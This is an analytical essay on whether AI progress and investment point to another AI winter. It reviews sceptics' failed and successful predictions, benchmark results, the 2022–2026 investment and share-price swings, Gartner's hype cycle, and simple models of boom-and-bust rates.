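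Neural networks benefited from this long growth in computing power. Researchers at Bell Laboratories began training networks to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, using data from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 commercial machines were using the technology to read cheques. Yann LeCun, one of the researchers, later explained the 2012 image-recognition result in an email that Grace quotes. The winning team had an error rate of 15 per cent when everyone else had 25. LeCun said the team had used his "good old" type of network with a few tricks, and that efficient use of graphics chips had let them train it in about a week. He had an obvious interest in crediting his own method. But if he was right, much of the breakthrough consisted of running an idea from the 1980s on computers that had kept improving while few people cared about neural networks.

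### Were these tasks chosen because they improved?

Grace raises the main objection to such evidence: people write about problems where progress is fast and work hardest on those with a score. She therefore treats many of her estimates as optimistic. According to one of her sources, better algorithms sped up a certain physics simulation ten-million-fold between 1970 and 1995, while hardware sped it up a thousandfold. The claim comes from a report arguing for more spending on simulations, so its authors had a strong incentive to pick a spectacular example.

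The objection is weaker for chess, because researchers chose it before anyone knew how it would turn out. Claude Shannon proposed it as a problem for computers in 1950. DARPA likewise picked speech recognition in 1971, when the best systems could recognize a few hundred words and needed a pause after each one. In 1997 an astrophysicist told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go, but it took less than twenty.

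The objection is much stronger as a criticism of what the list leaves out. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who knew the field, told Grace's colleagues that software for understanding language and images tends to plateau well below human ability. He gave the example of a 1979 program that correctly extracted about 40 per cent of the facts in certain newspaper stories. More than thirty years later, he thought, the best systems managed a little over 60 per cent. He warned that the two figures were not comparable and that the first came from a student's demonstration program. Even so, the progress he described was very different from that shown by the chess ratings.

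Some of these plateaus were temporary. In 2012 the speech researcher Roger Moore thought that error rates for ordinary conversation were levelling off at between 20 and 50 per cent. In 2016 Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.9 per cent on a standard set of telephone calls (*Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy*, Speech Technology). *Human parity in conversational speech recognition*, by the company's researchers, said their system did slightly better than human transcribers. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) objected that the test consisted of 40 conversations between native English speakers, and that the same systems still failed for many other people. Both claims could be right, since a system can match people on a fixed set of recordings without being as adaptable as they are.

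No single score tracks common sense or general-purpose robots from the 1970s to the 1990s, though both may have improved. Rodney Brooks and his students built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings, and by the early 2000s the company they founded had sold millions of vacuum cleaners based on this approach. These robots could cross a living room but were far from being able to tidy it. The slipping deadlines of Douglas Lenat's Cyc project suggest that progress on common sense was slow.

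Programs can also improve at a fixed task without solving the general problem that made the task interesting. In the 1970s, researchers used pairs such as "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" to argue that a program could not parse English without knowing facts about the world, such as that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Statistical parsers became accurate without such knowledge, by learning which patterns were common. A forecaster would have been badly misled by treating parsing accuracy as a measure of understanding, or by assuming that parsing could not improve until common sense did.

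A forecaster in 1980 who started from a chess rating of 2,000 points and expected programs to gain 38 to 50 points a year would have predicted that they would reach Kasparov's eventual peak of 2,851 between 1997 and 2003. Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in 1997 and programs passed that rating in 2006, so the forecast would have been quite good, and assuming slower progress because of the coming AI winter would have improved it little. But the chess ratings could not have been used to predict when a machine would hold a conversation, because the programs were improving only at chess.

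## Predicted winters and the boom since 2018

Since 2018, critics have repeatedly predicted another AI winter or said that progress was stalling. Most gave no date or measurement that could prove them wrong. Those who made specific technical claims usually underestimated neural networks, though some were right about particular products, especially self-driving cars. Private investment in AI fell sharply in 2022 and 2023, but the technology still advanced quickly.

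### Piekniewski and self-driving cars

VentureBeat's *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018) reprints a blog post from May of that year by Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher. He compared predicting a winter to predicting a stock market crash, which is almost certain to happen at some point but impossible to date. He was "pretty positive" that a winter was coming, perhaps soon, a prediction that no later event could refute. Some of his evidence was thin. For example, he took it as a sign of fading confidence that the AI researcher Andrew Ng had gone from 0.8 tweets a day in 2016 to 0.26 in 2018.

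His technical argument was easier to check. Piekniewski doubted that a network a thousand times bigger than AlexNet would give qualitatively better results, because accuracy at classifying images had levelled off. AlexNet, which won the 2012 image-recognition contest, had about 60 million parameters, or adjustable weights. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many. It wrote fluent text and could attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for. Piekniewski was wrong about deep learning as a whole, though he may have been right about image classifiers, since GPT-3 had a different design and learned from text.

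Piekniewski was right that the self-driving car industry would miss its deadlines, but the technology did not fail. In an October 2018 follow-up, *AI Winter*, he pointed out that Tesla had not made its promised driverless trip across America, that General Motors was behind schedule, and that Waymo's test cars had trouble merging onto freeways. He thought Waymo was nowhere near serious deployment. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. But Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, and by November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). California barred them from freeways that month, after several had driven into a construction closure.

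Other claims in the follow-up were soon out of date. Piekniewski wrote that the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* remained unsolved, then added three days later that OpenAI had apparently beaten DeepMind to it. He mocked OpenAI's *Dota 2* program for losing to human players, but it beat the world champions in April 2019. He also argued that a sold-out AI conference did not count against him because hype lags behind reality, but by that reasoning a boom of any length would be no evidence against a coming winter.

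### A plateau in 2020 and a wall in 2022

In January 2020, a reporter for the BBC's *Researchers* asked people in the field whether a winter was near. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". Others disagreed, including Neil Lawrence of Cambridge, who thought the industry was still in its "wonder years". Nobody in the article gave a date for a winter or a way to measure one. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook came closest to a technical claim, saying that more data and computing power would not suit every problem and that systems needed to learn more from less data.

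Eleven days after the article appeared, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their "scaling laws", which showed that language models' text prediction improved smoothly and predictably as developers added data, parameters and computing power. OpenAI released GPT-3 that summer, and in November DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them. The researchers who sensed a plateau were well informed about the previous few years, but that knowledge did not help them foresee these advances.

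Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing critic of neural networks, attacked the scaling laws in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). His main objection was that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so a model could improve on Kaplan's measure without becoming more intelligent. He cited research in which models larger than GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. When he and Ernest Davis asked GPT-3 to continue a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model had the person drink it and die. He also described a contest at the game *NetHack* in which a rule-based program beat the best neural network by three to one. He argued that reliable AI would have to combine neural networks with explicit symbols.

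Marcus hedged his central claim, writing that the field "may already be" running into limits. But if progress in reasoning and common sense had been close to a wall, models should have improved little over the next few years, and OpenAI released ChatGPT eight months later and the much more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Marcus was right that size alone would not make models reliable, and larger models still state falsehoods with confidence. He was also right that developers would need more than scale. They later trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them write and run code. If running code counts as manipulating symbols, developers have adopted part of his remedy, though they built it around the large networks he doubted.

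He later made a narrower claim, writing in Fortune in February 2025 that "pure scaling" had failed to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across all kinds of tasks. This claim is much easier to defend, but it is compatible with very rapid progress, so it does not support a forecast of a winter.

### Marcus's bets

Marcus has also made some of the most testable sceptical predictions. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk, who expected AGI by 2029, a $100,000 bet, which Musk did not take. The bet was on five tests that Marcus had compiled with Davis, and AI would have to pass at least three to count as AGI. The Next Web (2022) lists the tests as predictions of what AI would still be unable to do in 2029, starting with watching a film and explaining the characters and their conflicts.

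In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, while Marcus risks only $2,000. At those odds Brundage would need to be about 91 per cent confident of winning to expect to break even.

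Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need professional skill, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases. The other four are at the limit of human ability, and AI must do at least two of them for Brundage to win, even if it does all the other tasks. These four appear to be writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. By late 2026 AI systems were producing computer-checked proofs of major open conjectures, so the mathematical task looks much easier than it did in 2024. The other three depend much more on the judges' taste.

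The odds depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus at one point gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). On a related question, they gave a 96 per cent chance that more than two of the achievements he had proposed would happen before 2030. If that question refers to the five tests of 2022, the same community expected Marcus to win his later bet and would have expected him to lose the earlier one. A sceptic can therefore be right that AI won't write prize-winning novels by a given deadline and still underestimate what it will soon do in most offices.

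### Did scaling stall in 2024 or 2025?

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. When an interviewer for Communications of the ACM told Marcus that several people in the field now saw diminishing returns from language models, he replied that he had coined the phrase in his 2022 essay.

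The reports were largely right about the one method and the few models they covered. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers within five months. But people who concluded that AI as a whole had stalled were proved wrong within weeks, when OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 December 2024.

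In a survey that ran at the turn of that year, 421 people forecast AI's performance in 2025. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Before o3 | With o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
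| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |

The organisers recruited participants mainly through social media and an AI newsletter, so they were not typical of the public. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The participants still underestimated progress on two of the four benchmarks, though they overestimated it on the software test, where scores rose by only nine points after o3. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks like these are tidier than real work, so the scores exaggerate how much more useful the models became, but they do rule out a general stall in 2025.

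GPT-5 disappointed many users when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had compared it to an expert with a doctorate, but many found it only somewhat better than o3, and some demanded the return of an older model whose manner they preferred. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI never got much better than this. Few critics said what they expected to see or by when, so these reactions mostly expressed a mood. GPT-5 was also a poor test of scaling, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train it than it had for GPT-4.5.

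Progress did not slow afterwards. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch originally set so that GPT-5 scored 150. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to that month's *The Epoch Brief*. The gain of 24 points in 15 months works out to about 19 a year, whereas the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ending the comparison at a record-breaking model slightly overstates the pace, and each point on the index does not represent the same gain in usefulness. But if the technology had plateaued in August 2025, the best score should hardly have moved.

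### Forecasts that were too optimistic

People who expected rapid progress have also been badly wrong, as Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky were in the 1960s. The car makers' dates in the table come from Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018). In his 2022 essay, Marcus quoted Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology, and in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* he quoted Musk's 2024 forecast.

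| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2015 | A fully autonomous car on the road in 2018 | Tesla did not have one |
| General Motors | Driverless cars in 2019 | Missed the date, then gave up robotaxis in 2024 |
| Ford | Driverless cars in 2021 | Closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists within five years | Not one radiologist replaced by 2022, by Marcus's account |
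| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Did not happen |

Marcus challenged the last of these at once, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus recounts. The bet heavily favoured the sceptics because, under the terms in Marcus's *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, they would win if there was a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI couldn't.

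The optimists were wrong about radiology and driving, jobs in which rare cases matter and a mistake can kill someone, so a program that is right most of the time cannot replace a person. The forecasters were much closer when they predicted scores on a defined test. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022 and found that both the predictions and the reasoning behind them were generally wrong. Confident forecasts of a new era therefore deserve as much suspicion as confident forecasts of a winter.

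### The investment fall of 2022 and 2023

Investors pulled back from AI in 2022, when interest rates rose and technology shares fell. The figures below for investment, job advertisements and training costs come from the AI Index's 2023 and 2024 editions. The layoff figures come from Layoffs.fyi, a website that collects announcements by technology companies.

| Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
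| Private investment in AI worldwide | Down 27% | Down a further 7% |
| Private investment in generative AI | About $3 billion | $25.2 billion |
| AI's share of US job advertisements | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Technology workers laid off | About 165,000 | About 264,000 |
| Estimated computing cost of leading models | $12 million (Google's PaLM) | $78 million (OpenAI's GPT-4); $191 million (Google's Gemini Ultra) |

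This was proportionally nearly as large a cut as DARPA made to AI and robotics between 1987 and 1989. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both released in these years, yet a historian with only the first, third and fourth rows might well date a third AI winter to them. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam and its predecessor in the bottom tenth, though a later analysis put GPT-4 lower.

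Total venture investment and spending on the most advanced models can move in opposite directions because they are mostly different money. The investment total covers thousands of start-ups that call their products AI, in fields from medicine to delivery. It excludes what companies such as Google spend from their own profits, including the whole cost of training Gemini Ultra. The computing for GPT-4, one of the leading models, cost less than 0.1 per cent of the $92 billion that investors put into AI companies in 2022. Within the total, generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) received eight times as much in 2023 as in 2022, while investment in all other AI fell by nearly 30 per cent.

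Layoffs are misleading for a similar reason. In January 2023 Microsoft announced both 10,000 job cuts and a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Most people laid off by technology companies in these years had never worked on AI.

The episode is good evidence that a fall in AI investment need not slow the technology, but this fall was short and partial. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, so the money for it was already committed. The leading AI companies never ran short of money. By 2024 private investment was growing again, rising 45 per cent that year, and AI's share of American job advertisements had recovered to 1.8 per cent. If cuts take five to ten years to have their effect, as Hendler argued about the 1970s, a two-year dip might have almost no visible effect.

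A similar fall would also be harder to withstand now, because leading models have become so expensive. Anthropic reportedly spent $10 billion developing its Claude 5.5 models (Marcus 2026, *The great Generative AI unraveling*). That figure may cover much more than computing, so it is not directly comparable with the $78 million for GPT-4. Even so, a company that needs billions for each generation of models depends on investors, or on very large revenues, in a way that OpenAI did not in 2022.

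### Spending and share prices in late 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on data centres and the equipment inside them. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that this was 84 per cent more than a year earlier and equal to 84 per cent of what the four had spent in all of 2024. In January they had planned to spend at least $640 billion in 2026. By October the forecast was $720–740 billion, a range that EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) also gives. Microsoft still wanted as much capacity, but lowered its own forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were delivering it late.

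Technology shares, however, fell sharply on 5 November, after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections made investors fear that new restrictions would slow the building of data centres. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq 100 index was on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value that day. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30 per cent of the American data centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Jensen Huang then left as head of the chip maker Nvidia, some of whose most advanced chips had ended up in China.

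On 16 November Marcus declared that the bubble seemed to have "finally popped", and in *Game over, man* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic could still sell its shares to the public that Thursday. The company sold them at $83 each. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November and the market rose sharply, but two days later Nvidia fell by more than 7 per cent and Anthropic was trading at about $79 (ABC News, *Stocks tumble as tech sell-off resumes; Nvidia falls 7%*, 2026). By 4 December Anthropic's shares were about 45 per cent above their offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026).

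The wider market was nearly as erratic. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the last week of November with its biggest weekly gain in more than a year (Sinkewicz, *Wall Street stages major comeback during Thanksgiving-shortened trading week*, 2026). Over the month, the Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, lost 3.8 per cent (The Bull, *Nasdaq Composite Finds Some Relief Into December*, 2026), a very small fall if a bubble was bursting. It rose again on 1 December, when Xinhua described a continuing recovery in AI shares (*U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). Three days later Nvidia fell by about 8 per cent and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, by 12 per cent.

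American employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, the most since May 2024, but cut slightly more jobs than they added in November. Neither figure separates AI work from other work. AI's share of job advertisements fell in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, so weak hiring alone is not good evidence of a winter.

### Is it a bubble?

The strongest argument that AI is a financial bubble starts with the gap between spending and income. If the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026 on assets that last six years on average, they would need about $122 billion a year to recover the cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI had a combined annual revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, before expenses, according to Epoch AI. Investments in 2027 would add to the amount to be recovered.

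Marcus argues that profits may not catch up because the leading companies use similar methods and data, so none can stay far ahead and they compete on price. He has made this argument since 2023, and prices have fallen while profits have remained scarce. He also thinks too much of the demand for chips depends on Nvidia, which invests in companies that then buy its products. If Nvidia became more cautious, some of its customers might be unable to pay. CoreWeave's shares fell 54 per cent in the six months to mid-November, and according to Reuters the cost of insuring its debt reached a record.

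Professional investors have also become more doubtful. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, cites Bank of America's November survey of fund managers. The share who thought companies were investing too much in AI exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points, and 52 per cent expected at least one of the largest builders of AI infrastructure to announce a cut within six months. Unlike most talk of bubbles, that prediction can be tested, and the result should be known by about May 2027.

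The best reply is that customers are buying. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in cloud computing at both companies in October. The three AI developers' revenue grew about 4.8-fold during 2025, from $6.4 billion to about $30 billion. The forecasters in the survey, who were unusually confident about AI, had expected only $16 billion. Another year of growth at that pace would bring revenue to about $144 billion, more than the annual cost in the example. The comparison is also too harsh on the cloud companies, which use their data centres for much besides these three customers and can fund the centres from other profitable businesses.

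Growth on that scale may not last. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the last quarter of 2026. High revenue also doesn't mean a company is profitable, since it can sell a great deal of computing at a loss. There is fairly strong evidence that some firms, particularly those that rent out chips, have borrowed and built too much, but only weak evidence that demand for AI is imaginary. Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

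### A crash in shares is not a stall in technology

Share prices can fall without any bad news about the technology. A share is worth what investors expect to receive in future, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, $100 of profit ten years away is worth about $68 today. At 5 per cent it is worth about $61, or 9 per cent less. Higher rates therefore lower share prices most for companies whose profits lie far in the future. Traders in early December 2026 expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates within days, so some of the movement in AI shares was unrelated to what the models could do.

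Competition can improve the technology while making AI companies' shares worth less. If five companies have equally good models, they will cut prices until most of the benefit goes to their customers. Marcus's argument that nobody has a lasting lead is therefore a good reason to doubt the valuations of AI companies, but a poor reason to expect slower progress. Shares could also gain value if progress stopped, because a company with cheap computing and loyal customers might be able to raise prices and stop spending billions on the next model.

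The dot-com crash is the clearest example of a technology that kept spreading after its bubble burst. The Nasdaq Composite fell by 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, and did not return to its peak until 2015. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who tracked internet traffic at AT&T and then at the University of Minnesota, estimated that American traffic roughly doubled each year through the crash. A forecaster who used share prices to predict internet use would have expected a collapse in the years when traffic quadrupled. Traffic growth slowed to perhaps 50 or 60 per cent a year by the middle of the decade.

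Investors had still misjudged the technology. During the boom, telecommunications companies claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is nearly thirteenfold growth a year. They laid enough optical fibre for that, and most of it was unused when the crash came. Traffic was growing very fast, but not nearly fast enough to pay for the networks. AI companies could make the same mistake if, for example, they took on debts that required revenue to quadruple every year and it only doubled.

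Stringham compares asking whether AI is overvalued now to asking whether the internet was overvalued in 1996, when some parts of it were and others were not. The comparison is less reassuring for shareholders than it sounds, because the Nasdaq nearly quadrupled between the end of 1996 and its peak, then fell below its 1996 level in 2002. Sceptics who sold in 1996 seemed wrong for more than three years but were eventually right about prices. A prediction that people would stop using the internet would have been wrong throughout.

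Internet traffic, though, measures how much a technology is used, not how much it improves. The fibre was already in the ground in 2002 and would last for decades, so new owners could buy it cheaply from bankrupt companies and use it. People could likewise keep using existing AI models after a crash, probably at lower prices. But building better models takes new spending on chips that become outdated within a few years. The dot-com record is therefore stronger evidence that AI would stay in use than that it would keep improving at its present pace.

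## Do hype cycles predict anything?

In the "hype cycle", a new technology attracts too much enthusiasm, then too much disappointment, and finally steady use. The dot-com crash is a favourite example, and Gartner, a technology advisory firm, has published charts based on the idea since 1995. Most technologies don't follow this pattern, so a forecaster can't rely on it to tell whether an AI slump is due. Other attempts to find a cycle in AI's history rest on two or three events.

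### Gartner's curve

Gartner divides the early life of a technology into five stages.

| Stage | What Gartner expects |
|---|---|
| Innovation trigger | A breakthrough or demonstration attracts publicity, often before anyone has a usable product |
| Peak of inflated expectations | The press reports early successes, and some companies buy |
| Trough of disillusionment | Trials disappoint, interest fades and some suppliers fail |
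| Slope of enlightenment | Better products appear; at the start, often far fewer than 5% of likely users have adopted the technology |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream use takes off, at about 30% of likely users |

The percentages come from *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), in which two Gartner analysts explained the firm's method. Their curve shows a technology's "visibility", roughly how much and how favourably people talk about it. They draw performance and adoption as separate curves, and expect suppliers to keep improving their products during the trough. Even a correct forecast of a trough would therefore not imply that the technology will stop improving.

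Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus, looking at stock market activity, media mentions and clients' enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. Linden and Fenn write that hype counts for more in the early stages and maturity in the later ones, but they give no formula for combining such evidence. The lack of a formula makes AI hard to place today. Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, which would put it near the plateau. AI companies' share prices and the publicity around AI look more like the peak, which would imply the opposite forecast.

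Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies "will inevitably progress" through enthusiasm and disillusionment, but they allowed for many exceptions. The cycle can take two years or two decades. Instant messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies work but never find enough users, and others become extinct when a competitor overtakes them. AI was one of their "phoenix" technologies, which go through enthusiasm and disillusionment repeatedly. With this many exceptions, the model is compatible with almost any history. The phoenix label was a fair summary of AI's reputation up to 2003, but it can't be used to predict when the next fall will come or to tell when a phoenix has matured.

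### How many technologies follow it?

In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examined 46 technologies on Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009. For tidal power, solar panels and a method of turning coal into gas before burning it, they compared Gartner's placements with counts of news articles and internet searches. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" the approach and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

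Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, also looked for the pattern in Gartner's records and found inconsistencies. They used the same 46 technologies, so the two papers amount to one test. That test was also rather hard to pass, because seven years of charts can't show a full cycle for a technology that takes a decade or two, as new kinds of power station might.

Michael Mullany, a technology investor, covered a much longer period in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016). He wrote his review of Gartner's past charts after searching for one and finding nothing useful. Few of the technologies had gone through a recognisable cycle, and Gartner had missed most of the important ones in their early years. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "Not that well." The 1995 chart, for example, showed speech recognition as almost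 mature, decades too early.

The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It found that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These figures imply that about half of all technologies reach the trough. Cloud computing and social media spread without a bust, while carbon nanotubes went through a boom and bust and have not recovered.

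These are rough estimates, because they depend on Gartner's judgements of where each technology stood. They are also hard to apply to AI, which by the usual account has already recovered from two troughs. The article shows how misleading a change of mood can be. When it appeared in August 2024, AI shares had fallen, and 5.1 per cent of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4 per cent earlier that year. Only about the same share planned to use it in the coming months. The figure of a quarter in late 2026 may come from a broader survey question, but different wording is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise.

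### Roman and Bertolotti's model

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) describes the cycle with a mathematical model built in three steps.

The first step describes how a technology grows towards a ceiling. If *y* is its level (its performance, output or demand), *u* the ceiling and *r* a growth rate, then:

change in *y* = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*)

With *r* at 0.01 and a ceiling of 100, a technology at level 10 gains 0.09 per unit of time. At level 50 it gains 0.25, at 90 it gains 0.09 again, and at 100 it stops growing.

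Progress in related technologies can raise the ceiling. The model subtracts this technology's level from that of each related technology and adds up the differences. If the total is positive, the ceiling rises by that total multiplied by a diffusion rate, *σ*. If the ceiling rises to 200, the technology that had stalled at 100 starts gaining 0.5 per unit of time. Roman and Bertolotti have in mind cases like computer chips, whose clock speeds levelled off before manufacturers made further gains by putting several processors on one chip.

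In a simulation of ten technologies, each linked to five others on average, fast growth with slow diffusion led to earlier stagnation at a lower level. In the model's equations, ceilings rise only while some technologies are behind others, so fast growth may have closed those gaps before the ceilings had risen far.

The second step adds a market, with supply *x*, demand *y* and investment *z*:

- change in supply = *bz* − *dx*
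- change in demand = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
- change in investment = *αxy* − *cz*

The term *αxy* represents sales, which use up demand and attract investment. That investment becomes new supply, while old supply and investment gradually disappear at the rates *d* and *c*. Ecologists use similar equations for predators and prey. Because investors respond to past sales, supply can keep growing after demand starts to run out. Whether this causes a cycle depends on *α*, which sets how strongly sales attract investment. The table uses the paper's values for the other rates and a fixed ceiling of 100.

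| Value of *α* | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Investment is too weak and supply dies out |
| 0.001 to about 0.005 | The market settles; at 0.002, for example, demand stays at 50 |
| Above about 0.005 | Regular booms and busts continue indefinitely |

The third step gives each of the ten technologies its own market and lets related technologies raise that market's ceiling. Booms and busts now begin at lower rates of investment and are irregular. With *α* at 0.001, the markets settle if *σ* is also 0.001 but become chaotic if *σ* is 0.005. Chaotic means that small differences grow. Two simulations whose initial demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged. Each boom tends to be bigger than the last, until demand collapses to zero. If AI behaved like this, even an accurate model could not predict when a distant bust would come, because nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely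 enough.

Roman and Bertolotti compared the results by eye with trends in computer chips, the progress of language models, and 6.1 million transactions in NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership) between 2017 and 2021. The NFT market looks like the chaotic version of the model. But they chose their parameter values to illustrate types of behaviour, and write that these are "not intended to be a faithful calibration to real systems". They never fitted the model to AI funding or to sales of expert systems in the 1980s. The model shows that heavy investment could cause busts without any outside shock, but nobody has estimated *α* or *σ* for AI, so we can't use it to show that investment in AI is above the threshold.

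Their account of the 1980s is also hard to reconcile with their full model. They blame that winter partly on knowledge spreading too slowly between a few firms and laboratories, and partly on technologies depending too closely on one another. In the model, though, slow diffusion makes markets more stable. They advise slowing investment and encouraging the spread of ideas, even though faster diffusion is one of the model's two triggers of chaos. They suggest that spreading connections more evenly, so that no technology becomes a hub, would help to offset this.

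A proper test would fit the equations to part of a funding series and see whether they forecast the rest better than a simple trend. A good fit to the whole series would prove little, because the equations have six adjustable rates and there have been so few past cycles.

### What two winters can say about a rate

A simpler argument, which proposes no mechanism, is that AI has had two winters and so will probably have another. If winters start at random at a constant average rate, and two started in the 70 years after the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the best estimate of the rate is one every 35 years. That gives a 25 per cent chance of a new one starting in the next ten years.

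The estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from one winter about every ten years, on average, to one every 290 years. At the ten-year rate, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer winters in 70 years, and at the 290-year rate, there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing two or more. The table gives the same calculation for other counts.

| Winters since 1956 | Average gap in years (95% interval) | Chance of a new one within ten years (95% interval) |
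|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 (13 to 2,800) | 13% (0.4% to 55%) |
| 2 | 35 (10 to 290) | 25% (3% to 64%) |
| 3 | 23 (8 to 110) | 35% (8% to 71%) |

The first row applies if Haigh is right that there was no first winter, and the third applies if the troubles of machine translation and neural networks in the 1960s count as another winter. The choice of row matters, but less than the width of the intervals. On this evidence, forecasts of 5 per cent and 60 per cent for the chance of a winter by 2036 could both be reasonable.

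The true uncertainty is even greater because the rate has probably changed over time. A few government offices paid for most AI research in the 1960s, while today the largest spenders are companies with other sources of profit.

Counting booms instead of years gives a result that looks stronger than it is, because there were only two earlier booms and both ended in busts. If each boom had only a 16 per cent chance of ending in a bust, both would still do so 2.5 per cent of the time. Historians also tend to pick out booms because they ended badly. The number of AI papers grew rapidly from 2002 to 2007 and no bust followed, but hardly anyone lists that period as a boom.

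### A cycle from three dates

*The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) proposes a regular cycle in which early successes lead to philosophical criticism and then often to a winter. Chauvet dates the peaks of this criticism to around 1958, 1988 and 2018. The main critic in the first round was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that people don't think by following step-by-step procedures as a computer does. In 1988 Dreyfus and his brother Stuart renewed the criticism of symbolic AI, while Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain the structure of thought. Gary Marcus was among the critics of 2018.

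Three dates give only two intervals, and one of the dates is doubtful. Chauvet dates Dreyfus's criticism to 1958, but the report he quotes, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, came out in 1965. With that date, the intervals are 23 and 30 years. The third peak fell in the year Chauvet was writing, so he could not yet know whether criticism would keep rising.

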